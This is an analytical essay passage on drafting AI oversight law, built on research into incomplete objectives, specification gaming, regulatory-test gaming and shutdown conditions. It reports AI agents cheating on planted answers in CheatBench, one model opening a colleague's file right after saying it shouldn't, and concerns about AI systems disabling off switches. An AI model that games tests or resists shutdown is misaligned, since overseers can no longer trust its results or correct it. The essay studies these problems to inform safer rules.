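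## The parallel with giving objectives to an indifferent optimiser

Drafters have to write caps, deadlines and triggers before they know which cases will arise or who will handle them. Engineers have a similar problem when they give an AI system an objective. Both write an incomplete instruction for an agent that will not fill the gaps as they would. For the engineers, that agent is an indifferent optimiser, a system that pursues its stated objective and gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out.

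*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) divides AI alignment into specifying how a system should act and ensuring that it complies. People drafting oversight rules face both problems. A badly chosen threshold is a failure of specification. A secretary who suspends a critic's model to punish the critic is failing to comply, and better wording can only partly prevent that.

### Contracts that leave things out

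In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar behind regulatory markets, compare AI objectives with contracts. They start from an ideal that economists call a complete contingent contract, which sets an agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance. Nobody can write one in practice. People can't foresee everything, it costs money to cover even what they do foresee, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. People also leave some gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate or let a judge decide then.

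Engineers leave things out of objectives for similar reasons. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, assuming it would finish the race to earn them. The system scored more by circling a few targets without finishing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

In another example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because its objective doesn't mention vases. A human mover paid for each box would walk around the vase. The mover's contract doesn't mention vases either, but courts and social norms supply implied terms, and a mover who broke the vase could lose money or a good reference, or be embarrassed. AI statutes rely on implied terms too. Congress can't list every improper reason for suspending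 a model, so it has to assume officials know that an emergency power isn't for punishing people who buy hostile advertisements.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom also showed, in 1991, that when only some of a person's tasks can be measured, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the others. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores. If Congress judged an AI agency by how many incident reports it closed, the agency would probably close reports quickly and investigate few of them.

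### What optimisation does to an omitted good

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how bad the result can be. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them.

In an invented example, an AI system schedules 100 hours of an agency's staff time each week. The agency values two tasks, answering incident reports and searching for unreported dangers. Doubling the hours spent on either task adds one point of value, so *x* hours on reports and *y* on searches give a value of log₂*x* + log₂*y*, where *x* + *y* = 100. The system's objective counts only *x*.

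| Hours on reports (the objective) | Hours on searches | Value to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 10.64 |
| 50 | 50 | 11.29 |
| 80 | 20 | 10.64 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.81 |
| 99 | 1 | 6.63 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | −3.32 |

The system helps at first, because the agency had been neglecting its reports. Beyond 50 hours, each extra hour on reports does more harm than good, but the objective keeps rising. Increasing the time on reports from 99 to 99.9 hours raises the objective by less than 1% but removes nine-tenths of the remaining search time. Every further tenfold cut in search time lowers the value by another 3.3 points, with no lower limit.

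#### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for any incomplete objective under certain conditions:

- The person always prefers more of each feature, and having more of any feature uses up some of the shared resources.
- The objective rises with every feature it mentions and ignores at least one feature.
- The robot keeps going until the objective is as high as it can get.
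- Trade-offs eventually become bad ones. Formally, for any level of value *u*, the set of achievable states worth at least *u* is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing any feature far enough in either direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*.
- An omitted feature can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the robot will bring value down to or below any given level, however low, if the omitted feature has enough room to fall. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it a robot can pursue at least one incomplete objective to the end without causing this loss.

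A drafter can most easily change the condition about room to fall. If a rule reserved 20 hours a week for searches, the scheduler could never leave the agency worse off than it started. The loss is also limited if having none of the omitted good is merely bad. For example, if the value of each task grew with the square root of its hours, total value would fall from 13.4 to 10 as searches dropped to zero, but no further.

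An objective can also fail by including too much. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a small reward for reaching an intermediate step is enough to make a system stay there instead of going on to the real goal. An agency that got credit for opening investigations might likewise have little reason to finish them.

### Legal rules that miss their purpose

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) applies the same idea to statutes and treaties. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The article borrows three terms from AI research. The ideal specification is what the writer wants, the design specification is what the writer uses, and the revealed specification is what happens. The table applies these terms to the boat race and two of the article's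 legal cases.

| | Boat race | Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Audio Home Recording Act (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Win the race | Prevent nuclear threats from space | Control serial copying of digital music |
| Design | Score points | Place no nuclear weapons "in orbit" | Regulate devices that copy digital recordings, except recordings on computer drives |
| Revealed | Circle the targets | Soviet missiles that would come down before completing an orbit | MP3 players escaped the act |

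Some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is worth accepting. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule needlessly bans electric cars if its purpose is to keep out diesel fumes, and it fails to ban loudspeakers if its purpose is to keep the park quiet. But "no vehicles" is easier to follow than "do not annoy other visitors", and it leaves less to the judgement of whoever patrols the park.

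An overly broad rule is especially useful to a hostile implementer. Read literally, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking, made it a crime to break a website's terms of service or use an employer's computer for personal business. Millions of people did so every week, and prosecutors charged a few of them. A federal appeals court warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". The AI Kill Switch Act defines a covered incident loosely, which creates the same risk.

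A rule that covers too little is more useful to companies. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia altered two of its chips to fall within the limits and sold the new versions in China. Commerce closed the gap a year later.

Technology can also make a rule obsolete, even if it worked when officials wrote it. In 1991 the American government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. It raised the limit repeatedly, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that exceeded any limit, but officials kept using the measure until 2006. Training-compute thresholds could go out of date in the same way.

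LawAI recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the rule works, and updating it quickly. It admits that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as box-ticking. A larger problem here is that these remedies mostly assume a faithful implementer. Allowing judges or officials to depart from the text to serve its purpose lets them fix honest mistakes, but a purpose like "protecting national security" would excuse nearly anything. Fast updating carries a similar risk. The revised chip rule took effect less than a week after Commerce announced it, which was useful for closing a loophole, but comparable speed gave Anthropic 90 minutes' warning in June 2026. Drafters could get some of the benefit more safely by letting officials use a purpose clause only to narrow a coercive power, and by allowing quick updates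 only for rules that apply to every developer.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways regulation fails. One is a mismatch between what regulators value, the objective they set and the behaviour that results. For example, federal guidance treats a hiring process as suspect if it selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate. Companies often meet this threshold by discarding data closely correlated with the protected trait, even if that data best predicts who will do the job well.

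The other failure is a conflict between values. Agencies need racial data to check whether their programmes treat racial groups differently, but federal privacy law requires them to collect as little personal data as possible. Of 25 agencies, 21 reported data problems that hindered these checks. This conflict weakens the comparison with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where one person has one consistent set of preferences. Legislators want incompatible things, and sometimes they choose vague wording because they can't agree. There is then no single answer to what the drafters would have wanted, so somebody has to choose between the conflicting aims.

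### Tests that developers can game

AI statutes instruct developers as well as officials, and developers usually have more staff and money to spend on finding gaps. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) says that developers now organise entire pipelines around benchmarks and safety audits. It calls for oversight systems that can detect when their own tests are becoming less accurate, instead of replacing each test after someone has gamed it.

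Regulators can check in advance whether a test is open to one kind of gaming. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator who sees only a service's outputs and wants compliant companies to enter the market and non-compliant ones to stay out. Each company pays a fee to enter and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. The regulator tries to design licences so that only compliant companies expect to earn back more than the fee. Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of failing models also fails.

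Many sensible rules don't meet this condition. As a made-up example, suppose a service must refuse at least 70% of dangerous biology requests and at least 70% of dangerous hacking requests.

| Service | Biology requests refused | Hacking requests refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 50% | Fails |
| Model B | 50% | 99% | Fails |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 74.5% | 74.5% | Passes |

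The developer passes without improving either model. A developer could in principle pass any checklist of separate criteria this way, as well as requirements on a model's accuracy for its worst-served group. In a simulation, an equal mixture of three prohibited models got past a regulator who compared it with each of the three separately, but a regulator who also considered mixtures caught it.

Whether this is cheating depends on what the drafter wanted. The mixed service refuses 74.5% of each kind of request, which is enough if the drafter cares about the average response. But if the drafter wanted every model in use to be safe, the service fails, because a thief who stole Model A would have a model that answers half of all hacking requests.

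Singh and colleagues offer two fixes, and both have drawbacks. The regulator can fail every result that a mixture of failing models could produce, but this would also fail an honest developer whose single model refused 74.5% of each kind. Or the regulator can use a weighted average, which no mixture of failing models can pass. But with equal weights and a 70% threshold, Model A would pass by itself, because its strength in biology makes up for its weakness in hacking.

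For dangerous capabilities, it may be better to look inside the service and test each model separately. Singh and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the regulator sees only outputs, but a licensed auditor with access to the developer's systems could do it. This would also leave less to the regulator's judgement. If several developers use a known loophole in a rule, a hostile official can accuse critics of gaming the rule while accepting the same practice from friends as good engineering.

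### Unwritten expectations and current models

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents respect unstated expectations. It gave nine current agents hard assignments in settings such as a job interview or a competition, where a person would understand that the work should be their own. The assignments included planted ways to cheat, such as a file containing the answers. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Adding an instruction such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it.

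In one test, a manager wanted to assess Claude Opus 5's skill at designing proteins. After seven failed designs, the model located a colleague's submission, wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy it, and opened the file in its next action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had argued that AI systems would need to learn to read a community's norms and to count violations against an action. At least in this case, the model could state the norm but lacked enough reason to follow it. The tests can't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, because the opportunities were planted. But the wide range of scores suggests that indifference to unwritten expectations is a matter of degree, and that developers can reduce it.

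### Do the remedies match?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study several ways to make an incomplete objective safer. These methods correspond fairly well to three of the legal safeguards, though each match is imperfect.

#### Limits on discretion and bounded optimisation

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything its objective leaves out. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain, but the robot may be able to do very little. If the scheduler has to keep 80 hours for searches and the staff have no idle time, it can't add any hours to the reports. The tightest limits in the delegation model had a similar drawback, because they mostly hampered good officials.

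A comparable rule in the FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to lift any part of an order that isn't needed to prevent the danger. But nobody can list everything an order should leave alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge the same difficulty for robots. A cap on an order's length avoids this problem because it limits the damage even to things the drafter never thought of.

The parallel is weaker for a hostile official. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a worst-case robot that makes a tiny improvement in its objective while destroying an omitted good as fast as it can. The only safe response is to switch it off immediately, which in law would mean never granting the power. To get a more useful result, they assume an efficient robot, which gives up omitted goods only as far as it must to gain listed ones. An official who would ruin a company for a trivial gain in safety violates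 that assumption. Caps still reduce the harm such an official can do, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

#### Review rights and correction by overseers

Another remedy is for a person to check the robot at regular intervals and change its objective to whichever features matter most at the time. In the scheduling example, the agency should start with reports, because when reports get 20 hours, an extra hour on them is worth about four times as much as an extra hour on searches. If the system can move only 10 hours a week and the agency checks it weekly, the agency can stop it after three weeks, when the hours are evenly split. If the system can move 70 hours before the first check, the agency ends up worse off than it began.

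Correction therefore works only if it is fast compared with the action it corrects. American courts are often too slow, as Anthropic's case in Washington showed. Drafters can help by speeding up review or by making orders start small.

The overseer in the model also sees everything the robot has done, whereas a judge mostly sees the agency's file. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice, which often depends on information. A court that can cancel an order but can't see the evidence behind it has mostly formal authority. The court also corrects only one decision at a time. The overseer in the model changes the robot's instructions, but changing an official's instructions usually takes a new statute.

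#### Automatic triggers and shutdown conditions

The overseer can also send an OFF signal, after which the robot does nothing more. The closest legal equivalent is an order that expires after 45 days unless the secretary justifies a new one. Both stop an agent from continuing to do harm without anyone having to prove what the agent intended.

Most automatic triggers in AI law start a duty, whereas a shutdown condition stops action. Switching off the robot in the theoretical model is safe because the world then stays as it is, but a dangerous AI system may remain in use after officials stop acting. A shutdown condition therefore guards well against overreach but doesn't help against neglect, because neglectful officials have in effect already stopped acting.

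Legal triggers and AI shutdown conditions share one weakness. The party they bind may control whether they take effect. Researchers worry that an AI system could have a reason to disable its off switch, and the Obama administration decided for itself whether the bombing of Libya counted as "hostilities". Testing doesn't always reveal the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models did well on a test of whether they allowed interruption, but closer inspection showed that they had misunderstood the setting. Similarly, a legal trigger may look reliable only because it has never applied to an official who wanted to avoid it.

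### Where officials differ from optimisers

Most officials fill gaps in a rule roughly as the drafter would. They share the drafter's language and culture, and they know without being told that a safety power is for safety. They can also lose a lawsuit, an election or the respect of their colleagues. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress how much people's behaviour depends on guilt and shame, even when nobody is watching. Drafters can therefore give officials general words such as "proportionate", which would be reckless with an indifferent optimiser. Shame is least reliable in partisan disputes, though, because, as Hume observed, people's own side will approve of what they do for it.

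A hostile official is harder to guard against than an indifferent optimiser, which does harm as a by-product. Adding the omitted good to the optimiser's objective removes the harm. If the scheduler's objective included searches at their true value, it would settle on 50 hours for each task. A hostile director with the same target could record 50 hours of searching and spend them all at companies known to be safe. When a director opposes the purpose of the instructions, a judge or second enforcer outside the director's control helps more than making the instructions longer and more detailed.

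A careless official differs from both in optimising very little. Similarly, *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in AI models, found that Grok 4 Fast gamed none of its 400 tasks, because it gave up earlier than other models. The paper concluded that gaming takes ability, motivation and persistence. A careless manager would leave the agency's hours at 20 and 80, which forgoes a gain of about 0.6 points but doesn't drive searches towards zero. Any disaster would come from a danger that the manager failed to notice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes an agent that pursues its objective to the end. Rewriting the objective won't help either if nobody is pursuing it.

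Developers who design products to fall just under a threshold and ambitious agency heads whose careers depend on a published number most resemble an indifferent optimiser. Neither needs to be hostile to the drafters. The theory is therefore most useful for choosing what a statute measures and rewards, and for setting a minimum for the things it can't measure.
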